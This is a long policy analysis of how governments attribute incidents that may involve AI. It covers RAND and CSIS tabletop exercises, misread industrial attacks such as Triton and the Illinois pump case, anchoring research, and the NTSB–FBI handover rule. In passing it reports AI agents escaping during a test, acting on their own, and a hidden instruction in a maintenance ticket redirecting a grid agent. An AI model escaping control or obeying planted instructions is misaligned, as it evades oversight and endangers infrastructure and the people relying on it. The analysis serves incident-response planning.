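Fifty people took part in the four runs. Seven were current or former principals, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts, 15 of them junior. All eleven players in the last run had government experience, but only one of the twelve in the third did. RAND invited current officials from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. Its list does not include Justice or Homeland Security, whose agencies lead threat response and asset response under PPD-41, so the players may have known more about diplomacy and war than about helping a victim.

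### Three suspects and three responses

In every run, the players discussed who was behind the attack, and China's possible involvement was central. They favoured a different response for each suspect. The last column of the table, which is not from RAND's report, lists the probable consequences of a wrong guess.

| Suspected source | Response the players favoured | China's role | Likely cost if the guess is wrong |
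|---|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act assertively to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy | A confrontation with a country that may be under attack itself, and the loss of its help |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member | If China did it, the attacker learns the coalition's plans; if AI agents did it, they spread while investigators look for people |
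| AI agents acting on their own | Cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks | Essential partner | If China did it, the attacker gains time and learns where American networks are weak |

Smith and colleagues say it would be very difficult to mobilise quickly against China while seeking deep collaboration with it. If Washington suspects China and sends ships towards the Taiwan Strait, they deter nobody unless Beijing sees them, and when Beijing sees them it puts its own forces on alert. Chinese security services will then suspect that any American request for help is a trick.

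Stopping stray agents needs the opposite conditions. Chinese and American engineers would have to tell each other which of their networks the agents had reached. That would reveal each country's weak points, and neither would do this for a country it expected to fight within days. If Washington cooperates first, it has to hold its forces back and reveal its weak points before it knows that China is innocent. A small deployment combined with a limited request for help would probably fail at both.

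The report calls the players' preferred responses mutually incompatible, but this is much truer of the response to China than of the other two. Against both terrorists and stray AI agents, the players wanted China on their side, and one coalition could search for the people responsible and lock down networks at the same time. In the first days, then, officials may mainly need to know whether China was responsible, which investigators might establish sooner than exactly who or what was.

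Knowing where the agents came from would not show whether anyone intended the attack. If a Chinese company's agents escaped during a test, as OpenAI's did, investigators would trace them to China, but the right response would be cooperation. The players asked for a quick way to trace the agents' origin or owner, and for a way to tell whether an attack by an agent was accidental or intentional. Only the second would keep officials from mistaking such an escape for a Chinese attack. "Accidental" here seems to cover both accidents and autonomous misbehaviour.

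### Steps that help whoever is responsible

The players also looked for "no-regret" responses, which they would take whatever the source of the attack. They identified these:

- strengthening cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military assets, especially command and communications;
- isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised;
- making plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

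A "no-regret" step is one that doesn't depend on the source of the incident, but it can still do harm. For example, isolating a data centre may cut off a hospital that relies on it. The players knew that emergency measures would have serious side effects and asked for estimates of them. In all four runs, they questioned whether the United States could carry out a large shutdown. They did not know which systems were most at risk, so they used Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. Private companies own most of the systems, and foreign companies make some of the equipment.

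A line of communication with Beijing probably belongs on the list too. The players in all four runs wanted one for dealing with rogue AI, but it would be just as useful for questioning or warning China if China had attacked. The players also wanted to deter other countries from exploiting the crisis, but that step is not neutral, because a show of force near Taiwan would alarm Beijing whatever Washington's reason for it.

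The report doesn't name an agency to lead while the source is unknown. The no-regret steps make that choice less urgent, because a provisional lead could start on them while others investigated. The players thought the government would need outside help with the investigation. Many pointed out that AI expertise is concentrated in private companies, and that officials would depend on the owners of the affected networks to learn what the AI was doing.

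### Could the players have changed course?

The players said that they could not pursue certain options together. This does not show that a government that chose wrongly would be unable to switch later.

RAND's exercise could not test whether a government could switch from mobilisation to cooperation with China. The news in the second turn was the same whatever the players had recommended in the first. Nobody played China, so a group that had called for mobilisation could ask Beijing for help a week later without risking a refusal. In the second turn, players in every run said that cooperation with China would be vital. The report does not record what each group had recommended in the first turn, or what the players said when they looked back.

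Some steps are harder to undo than others. A government can lift sanctions and turn ships round, although the forces they alarmed may stay on alert. It can withdraw a public accusation with some embarrassment. It cannot take back an air strike, a cyberattack on a power station, or a description of weak American networks that it has given Beijing. A leader acting provisionally, without knowing the source, should therefore leave irreversible steps until last, even if they seem the most decisive.

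### What the players did and what the analysts concluded

Note-takers recorded the discussions, including needs that the players only implied. RAND analysts who had watched the runs then reviewed the notes and decided which judgements had mattered most. In each of the four runs, players discussed the source and several wanted the government to invest in faster attribution. The analysts inferred that attribution was the key to the whole response. This is plausible, but RAND has not tested whether faster attribution would lead to better decisions. RAND suggests giving players faster attribution in future runs.

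The design also favoured this conclusion. RAND withheld the attacker's identity and then asked the players to discuss it, so they were likely to find it important. RAND's summary of the first turn mentions both "implicated state actors" and the containment of AI agents, which suggests that the scenario pointed towards states and AI agents as suspects. The players also worked with courses of action that RAND had written and adjusted slightly between runs, so some of the conflict between the responses may come from those options.

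Four runs are too few to show how often officials would choose one path over another. In another *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident, which was run ten times with 119 participants. RAND also chose the players for the four runs partly for their work on AI or interest in it, so they may have taken the idea of a rogue agent more seriously than an ordinary cabinet would have in 2025. After the breaches of 2026, an ordinary cabinet might be nearly as ready to consider it.

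The exercise is better evidence of how officials might reason than of how they would act. The conflict between confronting China and asking for its help would exist even if no one had played the game.

### War games with an uncertain attacker

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, also ran games in which players were unsure who the attacker was. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, 2025) describes three games in which experts from government, industry and research played cabinet-level officials after a deadly cyberattack on the United States. At the end, the organisers asked whether the country was at war.

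| Suspected country | Attack | Confidence in the attribution | Players who said "at war" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Winter blackouts, with a few indirect deaths | Very low | 6 of 10 |
| China | Poisoned drinking water in Chicago, with tens of deaths | Low | 9 of 11 |
| Iran | Breach of the Hoover Dam, with thousands of deaths | High | 8 of 9 |

Doubt about the attacker slowed the players most in the Russia game. One security company blamed the Russian government, another suspected a group of activist hackers, and the National Security Agency had not reached a view. Some players wanted to accuse Russia at once, and others thought it was too early to retaliate. One said they had to "hurry up and wait". Some wanted room to back down in case the attackers turned out to be criminals.

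The votes are weaker evidence of this effect than the players' remarks. The death toll rose with confidence in the attribution, and Iran is a less dangerous opponent than Russia or China, so any of these differences could explain the votes. Harding acknowledges this and wants 30 to 40 more games to separate their effects. The written Russia scenario also states that Russian military intelligence launched the attack, before listing what the policymakers know. If the players read both parts, they were role-playing some of their doubt.

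In the China game, the crisis over Taiwan seems to have reduced participants' doubts about who was responsible. Tension with a hostile country is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but it does not show whether a particular agent was acting on orders. Stray agents could cause a blackout during a Taiwan crisis as easily as at any other time.

Most players in all three games said the attacker's intent did not matter. Ignoring intent makes some sense when the only question is how hard to retaliate against a state that has killed people. It would be a poor rule for AI agents, because there is no one to deter if nobody directed the attack.

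The games also suggest that a cabinet committee is poorly suited to running the recovery at home. In the China game, the players were eager to leave the domestic response to domestic agencies, and the transcript contains the word "Taiwan" 50 times and "Chicago" 11 times. This would do little harm if another body were already responsible for the victims, as one would be under PPD-41. In the Russia game, the attackers worked through American communications equipment, which complicated the National Security Agency's legal authority to look for them.

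CSIS exercises do not always leave the attacker uncertain. *Red Kraken*, its July 2026 exercise for members of Congress, made China the attacker from the start. In *Defense through Offense*, her testimony to a House subcommittee in January 2026, Harding (2026) proposed settling part of the question in advance. The United States would announce that it "will assume any cyberattack on critical infrastructure has a destructive intent" and respond accordingly. The policy might well deter states that count on American hesitation. Harding would still distinguish crime from hostile action by states.

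But under this policy, officials would start by assuming that somebody meant to destroy something, even if the contractor's wrong unit had caused the grid blackout. They might then demand more evidence of a mistake than of an attack. The announcement would also make it harder for a president to admit that there was no attacker. An exception for agents acting on their own would reduce the danger, but officials would need a quick way to recognise such agents, which RAND's players said they lacked.

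### European cabinets that knew the attacker

In three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, the players knew that the attackers were criminals. RAND Europe designed the exercises with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that fifteen to twenty officials in each country played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, to carry out large numbers of cyberattacks.

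Knowing who the attacker was did not help the officials judge how serious the situation was. They had no agreed threshold for when many separate cyberattacks become a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. Governments can set such a threshold in advance without knowing what will cause a future incident. A count of affected hospitals, for example, would work equally well for an attack, an accident or autonomous misbehaviour.

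The officials also had to rely on the developer's account of how risky its model was, because they had no independent means of testing it. They wanted governments to use public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information. That might work with a company that depends on the state, but the second turn introduced a rival model with open weights, equal abilities and few safeguards, and the officials then lost their leverage over FlowGPT.

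The fictional government had publicly supported and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting its own failure. If a model it had paid for caused harm and nobody yet knew why, such a government would have a reason to prefer a foreign attack to a fault in the model as the explanation. Ministers who had championed the company should therefore not choose the provisional lead or decide when the evidence justifies a handover.

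## Industrial incidents that were misread at first

The organisers of RAND's exercise told players in the second turn who had attacked them, but investigators of real incidents have to find out, and some have worked from a wrong answer for weeks. In 2017 engineers at a Saudi refinery mistook an attack for a mechanical fault. In 2011 officials in Illinois mistook a harmless login for a Russian attack. In 1998 the Pentagon knew that someone was breaking into its computers but suspected Iraq instead of the teenagers responsible.

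| Incident | First label | Actual cause | Time until corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi refinery, 2017 | Mechanical fault | Attack on the safety system | At least nine weeks |
| Illinois water pump, 2011 | Intrusion from Russia | Worn pump and a contractor's legitimate login | 12 days |
| Pentagon networks, 1998 | Possibly Iraq | Two Californian teenagers, helped by one in Israel | Nearly a month |

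### Triton: an attack taken for a fault

Petro Rabigh is a refinery and petrochemical complex on the Red Sea. Its safety controllers, a Schneider Electric product called Triconex, shut equipment down automatically when conditions become dangerous. On 2 June 2017 one of them halted the refinery's operations for no obvious reason. Engineers decided the controller had a mechanical fault, and the refinery was running again after seven days, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022).

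Intruders had been in the company's network since at least May, and had put malicious software, later named Triton, on the controller. Triton was meant to give them control of the safety system, so that nothing would stop the plant from becoming dangerous. The engineers were right that something had malfunctioned, but it was the intruders' software, which contained an error that made the controller shut down.

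The mechanical label rested mainly on the lack of any other explanation. E&E News, an American energy news service, reports that everything at the plant seemed to be working normally. Julian Gutmanis, a security specialist who helped to investigate the later shutdown, said that Schneider had checked the controller, treated the problem as mechanical and missed several red flags. In Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), Schneider replied that it had not been on site, and that the plant had sent the controller's main processors to Schneider's laboratory in California, which found no fault and returned them. If Schneider is right, nobody ever found a broken part, which should have counted against a mechanical cause.

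The mistake gave the intruders two more months, during which they ran their programs several times. On 4 August six controllers shut the plant down again. It stayed down for ten days and lost about $938,000 in revenue. Gutmanis said the worst case would have been a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide.

The simultaneous failure of six controllers was much harder to dismiss. Engineers searched more widely this time and found unusual traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations. A team from Saudi Aramco, which owned 37.5 per cent of Petro Rabigh, then found the Triton files.

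Finding them showed that it was an attack, but not who was behind it. The investigators could not at first rule out an insider. Iran became a suspect next, because it had a motive and a group linked to its government had also probed the network. In October 2018 the security company FireEye publicly linked the attack to a Russian state research institute in Moscow. US prosecutors later charged one of the institute's employees, according to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, but no court has tested the allegations. The indictment alleges that weeks after the second shutdown the intruders returned to search for files on how the refinery had responded, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. An operator that suspects an attack should therefore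 keep its incident records off the affected network.

### The Illinois pump: a login taken for an attack

In November 2011 a pump burned out at the Curran-Gardner water district near Springfield, Illinois. A computer contractor examined the control system and found a Russian network address in its log. He told the federal Environmental Protection Agency, and the news reached the state's terrorism and intelligence centre, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Sorry Vladimir, our bad*. On 10 November the centre issued a report, "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion", which blamed the pump's failure on an intruder in Russia. According to Greentech Media, the report also cited small glitches that staff had noticed for two or three months and passwords supposedly stolen from a software supplier.

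The Russian IP address came from a login by Jim Mimlitz, whose firm had helped to set up the control system. He had logged in on his mobile phone while on holiday in Russia, five months before the pump failed. According to the Associated Press (2011), investigators assumed that somebody had stolen his password and did not call him. A call would have been worthwhile even if they had been right, because the owner of a stolen password is a witness.

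ICS-CERT, the federal team for industrial control systems, heard of the state's report only on 16 November. Its staff went to the site, interviewed employees, inspected the equipment and read the logs with the FBI. ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), dated 23 November, found no evidence of an intrusion and described the basis of the state's report as "raw, unconfirmed data". An independent inspector later concluded that the pump had failed from physical and mechanical problems over time.

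No customer lost water, so the false report mostly damaged the credibility of official warnings. The consultant Joe Weiss published details of the state's report, and the press took up the story. TIME's *Hackers Blow Up Illinois Water Utility…or Not* noted that the supposed hack would have been the first known cyberattack to cause physical damage on American soil. RFE/RL, citing a Senate inquiry, says that the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office kept spreading the claim after the FBI had found it baseless. Officials told the Senate that the report had done its job, which was to "generate interest", according to a Wired article reposted as Infowarrior's *DHS Issued False ‘Water Pump Hack’ Report; Called It a ‘Success’*. This is a poor defence, because a report can attract interest without announcing a cause in its title.

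A similar false alarm followed at Burlington Electric, a Vermont utility. The company detected connections to network addresses listed by the government as used by Russian hackers, but many of them belonged to ordinary proxy servers that anyone could use (Fortune, 2017).

Officials still have reason to consider an attack when a pump fails. In July 2026 Minnesota revealed that hackers had targeted more than 30 municipal water and wastewater systems, and WIRED's *A Leaked Memo Ties Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Utilities to Iran* (2026) reported that one town's water plant had briefly gone down. It was reasonable to suspect an intrusion in Illinois, but it was a mistake to publish the suspicion as a finding before anyone had visited the site or called Mimlitz.

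### Solar Sunrise: the wrong attacker

On 1 February 1998 the US Department of Defense began detecting intrusions into its unclassified computers. By 23 February it knew of at least 11 compromised systems, according to an internal FBI message (1998). Investigators called the case Solar Sunrise.

The United States was then preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, told President Clinton that the intrusions might be the first shots of a real cyber war, perhaps fired by Iraq (The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*). The warning was based on the scale and timing of the intrusions and the difficulty of tracing them, since they came through universities, including Harvard. Officials had also recently been through Eligible Receiver, a surprise exercise simulating an attack on American computer networks, which raised more questions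 than it answered, according to the National Security Archive (2023). The exercise may have made them quicker to see a foreign state behind the real intrusions, though neither it nor the other evidence pointed to Iraq in particular.

Investigators became less sure of the label as they traced the connections. Hamre said that after about a week they were convinced the intruders were "probably hackers", but could not be sure because some of the activity came from overseas (*Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service). In late February the FBI raided the homes of two teenagers in northern California.

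The wrong suspicion did little harm because officials acted on it cautiously. When the press reported the intrusions on 26 February, officials said there was no evidence of an attempt to disrupt the Gulf deployments, according to Democracy Now!'s *Hackers Mount Electronic Assault on U.S. Military Computer Systems* (1998). They had not publicly accused Iraq, so they had nothing to withdraw. Repairing the computers and tracing the intruders were the right steps whoever was responsible. A retaliatory strike would have been a disaster, and it was one of the steps that players in RAND's exercise could not have undone.

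### What makes an early label stick

The first decision is which specialists to call. A plant's engineers, not its security staff, are usually responsible for its safety controllers, so in June 2017 the refinery turned to the manufacturer, Schneider. Schneider says it could test only whether the controllers were performing their safety function. In August the refinery told Schneider that this time it suspected a cyberattack, and an engineer responded within four hours. In Illinois, a terrorism and intelligence centre wrote the first report, and someone who knew about pumps examined the pump only later.

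The label also determines which evidence people ask for. The refinery's antivirus software had flagged traffic from a password-stealing tool, but engineers investigating a mechanical fault had no reason to ask about it. Idaho National Laboratory later counted 41 signs of the intrusion before the August shutdown and judged that staff had a good chance of noticing 14 of them. It compiled the list knowing there had been an intrusion, so the list probably overstates how obvious the signs were. Medicine has the same problem on a larger scale. In *Missed and delayed diagnoses in the ambulatory setting*, reviewers examined 181 diagnostic errors from malpractice claims and found that in 100 of them (55 per cent) nobody had ordered an appropriate test. The reviewers knew how the lawsuits had ended, which may have made the omissions look worse.

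Restoring service can destroy the evidence that an incident was mislabelled. Triton ran only in the controller's memory, and a reboot or loss of power erased it, so the California laboratory could not have found it by the time the processors arrived. The August shutdown cost the refinery roughly $94,000 a day, which put pressure on it to restart. Similarly, the physician Nikhil Mull and his co-authors list treatment begun before a diagnosis among the factors that increase the risk of error.

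Public statements make a label harder to withdraw. The Illinois claim passed from a contractor to a federal agency, a state centre and the press, each with less access to the log than the one before. Doctors call this diagnostic momentum, in which a tentative diagnosis gains certainty as it passes from one clinician to the next. SiliconANGLE (2011) reported that Weiss remained unconvinced after the official denial and asked whether a Russian address had been involved. A Russian address had been involved, but the denial covered only "malicious or unauthorized" traffic. Mentioning the contractor's holiday would have answered him better.

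### Experiments on first guesses

The classic work on anchoring is *Judgment under Uncertainty*, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent among those who saw 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

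Another of their experiments is closer to an investigation. They gave school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The first group's median estimate was 2,250 and the second's was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had probably worked out the first few steps and extrapolated too little from them. Investigators who begin with the controller or with the Russian address may also stay too close to their starting point. The comparison is limited, because both experiments measured quick numerical guesses by people with nothing at stake.

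Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, studied 100 real diagnostic errors, drawn from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospital quality reviews and voluntary reports. They read the records and interviewed the doctors where possible. Ninety of the errors injured the patient, and 33 patients died. Faulty thinking contributed to 74 per cent of the cases and organisational problems, such as poor communication, to 65 per cent. Premature closure was the most common single cause, and lack of medical knowledge was uncommon.

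The sample contained only errors, so it cannot show how often doctors stop at the first plausible diagnosis and are right, which may be most of the time.

### The case for a quick label

Responders need a working explanation because they can't test every possibility before they act. They use it to decide whom to call and what to check, and with experience they get it right more often than not. AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety site run by a US government agency, puts the usual estimate of diagnostic error at 10 to 15 per cent, so most diagnoses are correct. Nearly all pump failures are mechanical, and a refinery that treated every unexplained shutdown as sabotage would waste a great deal of money and soon exhaust its security staff.

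This argument is strong for familiar events but weaker for AI incidents, because first responders may never have seen one before. Being usually right is also not enough when the rare error is very expensive. To use invented figures, if one unexplained shutdown in 200 is an attack, engineers who always assume a fault are right 99.5 per cent of the time. If copying the controller's memory before each restart costs $20,000 in delay, doing it 200 times costs $4 million, which is still less than the cost of one missed attack if that is $10 million.

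Investigators can record a likely cause and still take precautions in case it is wrong. Petro Rabigh's engineers could have recorded "probably mechanical", copied the memory and restarted the plant. How far to go with precautions depends on their cost, and copying evidence is normally much cheaper than keeping a plant closed until everyone is certain.

### Do structured methods help?

Intelligence agencies teach "analysis of competing hypotheses", a technique that Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised to keep analysts from settling on an explanation too early. The analyst makes a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, marks where the evidence conflicts with an explanation, and prefers the explanation with the fewest conflicts over the one with the most support. In the June 2017 shutdown, "no fault found" would have counted against a mechanical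 cause. The shutdown itself fitted either explanation, so it should not have counted in favour of one over the other.

Experiments on analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique for weighing evidence against several explanations, have given mixed results. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, asked 24 people to judge the cause of the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. The US Navy had first blamed a sailor and later withdrew the accusation. Participants gave too much weight to evidence for the explanation they already preferred. The technique reduced this bias only among people without professional experience of analysis, whereas agencies train professional analysts to use it.

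Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, compared analysts who had just learned the technique with untrained colleagues. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final estimates were slightly less accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 analysts to use the technique or not. Those who used it skipped some of its steps. The evidence that the technique reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent. The two papers share authors and use a similar task, so neither independently confirms the other.

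These results do not justify making the technique compulsory in the first hours of an incident. Mandel and colleagues found a larger gain from combining the estimates of several analysts. Responders could imitate this by asking an engineer and a security specialist for separate opinions before either hears the other's, though nobody seems to have tested this in a live emergency. No table or average can make up for missing evidence. After the refinery's controller lost power, even the most careful analyst could not have included the contents of its memory in a table.

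Checklists might help, because they can prompt people to collect evidence as well as to think. Ely, Graber and Croskerry propose them for doctors, including lists of diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. The proposal is untested, and staff would probably not read a long list in the middle of the night. A short checklist for unexplained shutdowns could include copying the memory before cutting the power, calling the owner of any suspicious login, and treating a mechanical cause as unproven until somebody has found the broken part.

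## Flight TWA 800 and the rule for handing an investigation to the FBI

Since November 2000, US law has set out when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that establishes the causes of transport accidents, must hand the lead in an air crash investigation to the FBI. Congress wrote the rule after two crashes in which the agencies had disagreed about whether to look for a fault or a crime. The Saudi refinery and the Illinois water district had no rule about who should take over if the first explanation turned out to be wrong.

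### A fault or a crime

TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Paris, exploded off Long Island on 17 July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. The law at the time gave the NTSB's investigation priority over any other federal agency's, but the FBI opened a criminal investigation alongside it and soon dominated both investigations.

The FBI had good reason to suspect a bomb or a missile. A man was on trial for plotting to destroy American airliners, and the bombings of the World Trade Center and of a federal building in Oklahoma City were recent. Ten days after the crash, a bomb exploded at the Atlanta Olympics. Many witnesses had seen a streak of light in the sky, and the FBI's laboratory found traces of explosives on three pieces of the wreckage.

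This evidence weakened as investigators looked at it more closely. According to the NTSB's *In-flight Breakup Over the Atlantic Ocean* (2000), 258 witnesses described a streak, and most of their accounts fitted the path of the burning aircraft. CIA analysts also concluded that most witnesses had seen events well after the first explosion. However, 38 people described a streak rising almost vertically, which did not seem to fit the aircraft's path. Investigators had found traces of explosives, but no piece of wreckage had the pitting and cratering that a bomb or warhead leaves. The NTSB thought it quite possible that military ships, vehicles or personnel had transferred the traces to the wreckage during the recovery.

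Michael Marx, a former NTSB metallurgist, testified in May 1999 that sabotage was a reasonable theory while most of the aircraft lay on the sea floor (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Administrative Oversight of the Investigation of TWA Flight 800*, 2000). By the autumn of 1996 most of it was in a hangar and showed no damage from a bomb or missile, and he thought it unreasonable to keep pushing the theory. Marx was speaking with hindsight, and the FBI may have wanted to see the last pieces. The FBI ended its active investigation in November 1997, about a year after Marx thought it should have dropped the theory. In *Testimony of Lewis D. Schiliro*, Schiliro (1999) defended the 16 months of work on behalf of the FBI's New York office, which had examined more than 3,000 items for residue and found no evidence of a crime.

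The NTSB announced in August 2000 that fuel vapour had exploded in the tank in the centre of the wing. It found that the likely cause of ignition was a short circuit outside the tank, which sent excess voltage into it through the wiring of the fuel gauges (Flight Safety Foundation, 2001), but it could not be certain.

### Witnesses, cameras and a missing report

The NTSB had planned to interview the witnesses itself but dropped the plan when the FBI objected. The NTSB normally lets the companies and unions concerned take part in its inquiries, and the FBI did not want them to see confidential witness statements. For months the NTSB had only a briefing from one of its investigators, who had read the FBI's notes. In November 1996 the FBI let it see documents with the names blacked out and hold a few interviews. The NTSB did not learn who the witnesses were until about 21 months after the crash,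 and it then decided to rely on the FBI's documents for almost all of them.

Those documents were poor evidence of what people had seen. Agents had written summaries, often in their own words, and had not asked the witnesses to check them. Because the FBI suspected a missile, it had given agents a list of questions to ask, including "How long did the missile fly?" One summary recorded a fireball "upon impact", although nothing in it suggested that the witness had seen two objects meet. News reports also influenced the accounts. One witness, who was 31 nautical miles away, decided he had seen a missile after hearing about the crash in the media. This anchoring affected the evidence itself as well as how investigators read it.

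Marx testified that the FBI also banned cameras from the hangar, had its own photographer take the pictures, developed the film and, as he understood it, kept the prints in the building. In December 1997, a month after closing its active investigation, the FBI objected to the NTSB discussing the witnesses at a public hearing, and the NTSB dropped the subject.

The most serious dispute concerned a January 1997 report in which the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) attributed the explosion to a mechanical failure. Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the 1999 hearing, said the FBI had tried to suppress it, fearing that prosecutors would have to give the report to the defence if the case came to trial. James Kallstrom, who had led the FBI's investigation, denied suppressing it, according to The American Spectator's *The Ongoing Dissent Over TWA 800* (1999). The FBI produced an unsigned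 draft of a letter sending the report to the NTSB. *Delivery of ATF Report on TWA Flight 800 Crash* (1999), by the congressional audit office GAO, found that the NTSB had no record of receiving the report from the FBI and had only an unofficial copy from ATF.

Grassley accused the FBI of putting the flying public at risk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Accused of Risking Safety in TWA 800 Case*. The danger was probably smaller than he suggested, because the NTSB had recommended in 1996 that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft, reduce flammable vapour in fuel tanks, and in January 1997 the FAA ordered airlines to inspect certain wiring in the fuel tanks of all 747s. But Grassley was right to object to the secrecy, because a criminal investigator has a professional reason to hold back an opinion that might help a defendant, and in this case the opinion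 was correct.

### EgyptAir 990

On 31 October 1999, a Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo dived into the Atlantic off Massachusetts, killing all 217 people on board. The recorders indicated that a relief first officer had been alone in the cockpit when the dive began. Within about two weeks the NTSB was preparing to hand the investigation to the FBI. Egypt objected and wanted its own experts to study the cockpit recording, and the handover did not happen.

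The NTSB kept the lead and was ready to open its public file on the crash in August 2000 (NTSB, 2000). In 2002 it attributed the crash to the relief first officer's control inputs and said it had not determined why he made them. Egyptian investigators maintained that a mechanical fault caused the crash.

After TWA 800, the FBI was criticised for taking too much control of the investigation and keeping it too long. After EgyptAir 990, even the proposal to hand the investigation to the FBI caused a dispute, because Egypt took it as a sign that Washington had already decided an Egyptian pilot was guilty. A government whose company built the power grid's agent might react the same way if the FBI took over the blackout investigation. It would help if the rule said plainly that a handover is not a finding.

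### The statute, part by part

Congress added the rule on 1 November 2000. The Senate Commerce Committee's report on the bill, *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments* (2000), dealt mainly with protecting the NTSB. It said that criminal inquiries had impeded investigations of a ValuJet crash, a Fine Air cargo crash and an accident at an Indiana railway crossing, and that courts had in some cases stopped the NTSB from testing critical components. The bill also gave the FBI an orderly way to take over an investigation.

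The rule is in *General authority* (U.S. Code, title 49, section 1131(a)(2)). It first gives the NTSB's investigation priority over any other federal investigation of the same accident. This priority applies to aviation, road, rail and pipeline accidents, but not to major accidents at sea. Other agencies may take part in the NTSB's investigation, but not in deciding the probable cause.

The Attorney General decides whether the lead should move to the FBI, after consulting the NTSB's chairman, who does not have to agree. This decision is not neutral, because the FBI is part of the Attorney General's own department, but the FBI can no longer take over just by arriving with more people. Grassley had said there was "much doubt" about the FBI's legal authority to lead the TWA investigation.

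If the Attorney General finds that the circumstances "reasonably indicate" that a deliberate crime "may" have caused the accident, and notifies the NTSB, the NTSB must give up "investigative priority" to the FBI. The section does not define this term, but it presumably means that the FBI goes first when both agencies want the same witness or piece of wreckage.

The NTSB keeps its authority to continue investigating. This matters much more when the cause is in doubt, because somebody is still looking for a fault. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the crime was obvious, the NTSB gave the FBI technical help and did not plan its own reports on the four crashes.

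Under a separate provision, if a federal law enforcement agency suspects a crime and tells the NTSB, the NTSB must consult that agency and take the steps needed to preserve the evidence. This doesn't require a decision by the Attorney General or change who leads the investigation. The section also requires agencies to exchange relevant information in good time. That duty is older than the 2000 rule and was already law when ATF wrote its report, yet the NTSB got only an unofficial copy of it.

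### A low standard and no way back

The words "reasonably indicate" and "may" set a low standard. At the time, the Justice Department's guidelines let the FBI open a full criminal investigation when facts "reasonably indicate" a crime. The guidelines described this as substantially less than "probable cause", which American police need to make an arrest. (The NTSB uses "probable cause" in an unrelated sense, for the cause of a crash.) Investigators still needed specific facts, not just a hunch.

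A low threshold for handing over an investigation makes sense because the decision has to be made early. Suspects can flee, witnesses can forget, and a safety investigator may cut open a part that a court will want intact. If the FBI had to prove a crime before taking the lead, it would take over too late to collect the evidence. A mistaken handover also does less harm when the NTSB can continue its own work.

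At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, one speaker warned that aviation employees who now cooperate with the NTSB would use their right to remain silent if they feared prosecution. Handing an investigation to the FBI may therefore stop people who know why a part failed from talking, even when the cause was an honest mistake. This seems a good reason to require specific facts before a handover, and not to count the size of the disaster as one of them.

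The rule would probably not have kept the FBI from leading the TWA investigation. An aircraft had exploded without a distress call, witnesses had seen a streak of light, and a trial over a plot against airliners was under way. An Attorney General could reasonably have found that a crime may have been the cause. It is harder to say when the lead should have gone back to the NTSB, and the statute does not mention a return. Presumably the Attorney General could withdraw the determination, but the statute sets no date for reviewing it and gives the NTSB no right to demand a review.

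Marx's account suggests that such a right would have mattered for about a year. One remedy would be to make the determination expire after, say, 60 days unless the Attorney General renews it in writing with reasons. Returning the lead need not end the criminal case. When the FBI stopped active work in November 1997, it said it was ready to resume if new information justified it. The 2000 act also required the NTSB and the FBI to revise their 1977 agreement on investigating accidents, and a revised agreement could include terms for returning the lead. A statute would be firmer, because the agencies could not change it on their own.

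### Trying the rule on an AI incident

In the power grid example, the FBI would not take over the lead at 2:10, because eleven valid commands under the AI agent's own credentials are not specific facts that indicate a crime. A hidden instruction in a maintenance ticket would be enough to hand over the lead, even if nobody knew who wrote it. In the meantime, an FBI agent who only suspected a crime could have the logs and tickets preserved before an engineer restored the software. The duty to preserve evidence is the part of the rule most worth copying, because it applies in the first hours and does not require anyone to decide what caused the incident.

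The rule would have worked less well for the Hugging Face breach. On 16 July 2026, a break-in with stolen credentials would easily have met the standard for handing the investigation to the FBI. Four days later, OpenAI recognised the agents as its own, but nothing in the rule would have required the FBI to give back the lead. The FBI might have kept it to consider whether OpenAI itself had broken the law, when the urgent work was to find and stop the other agents.

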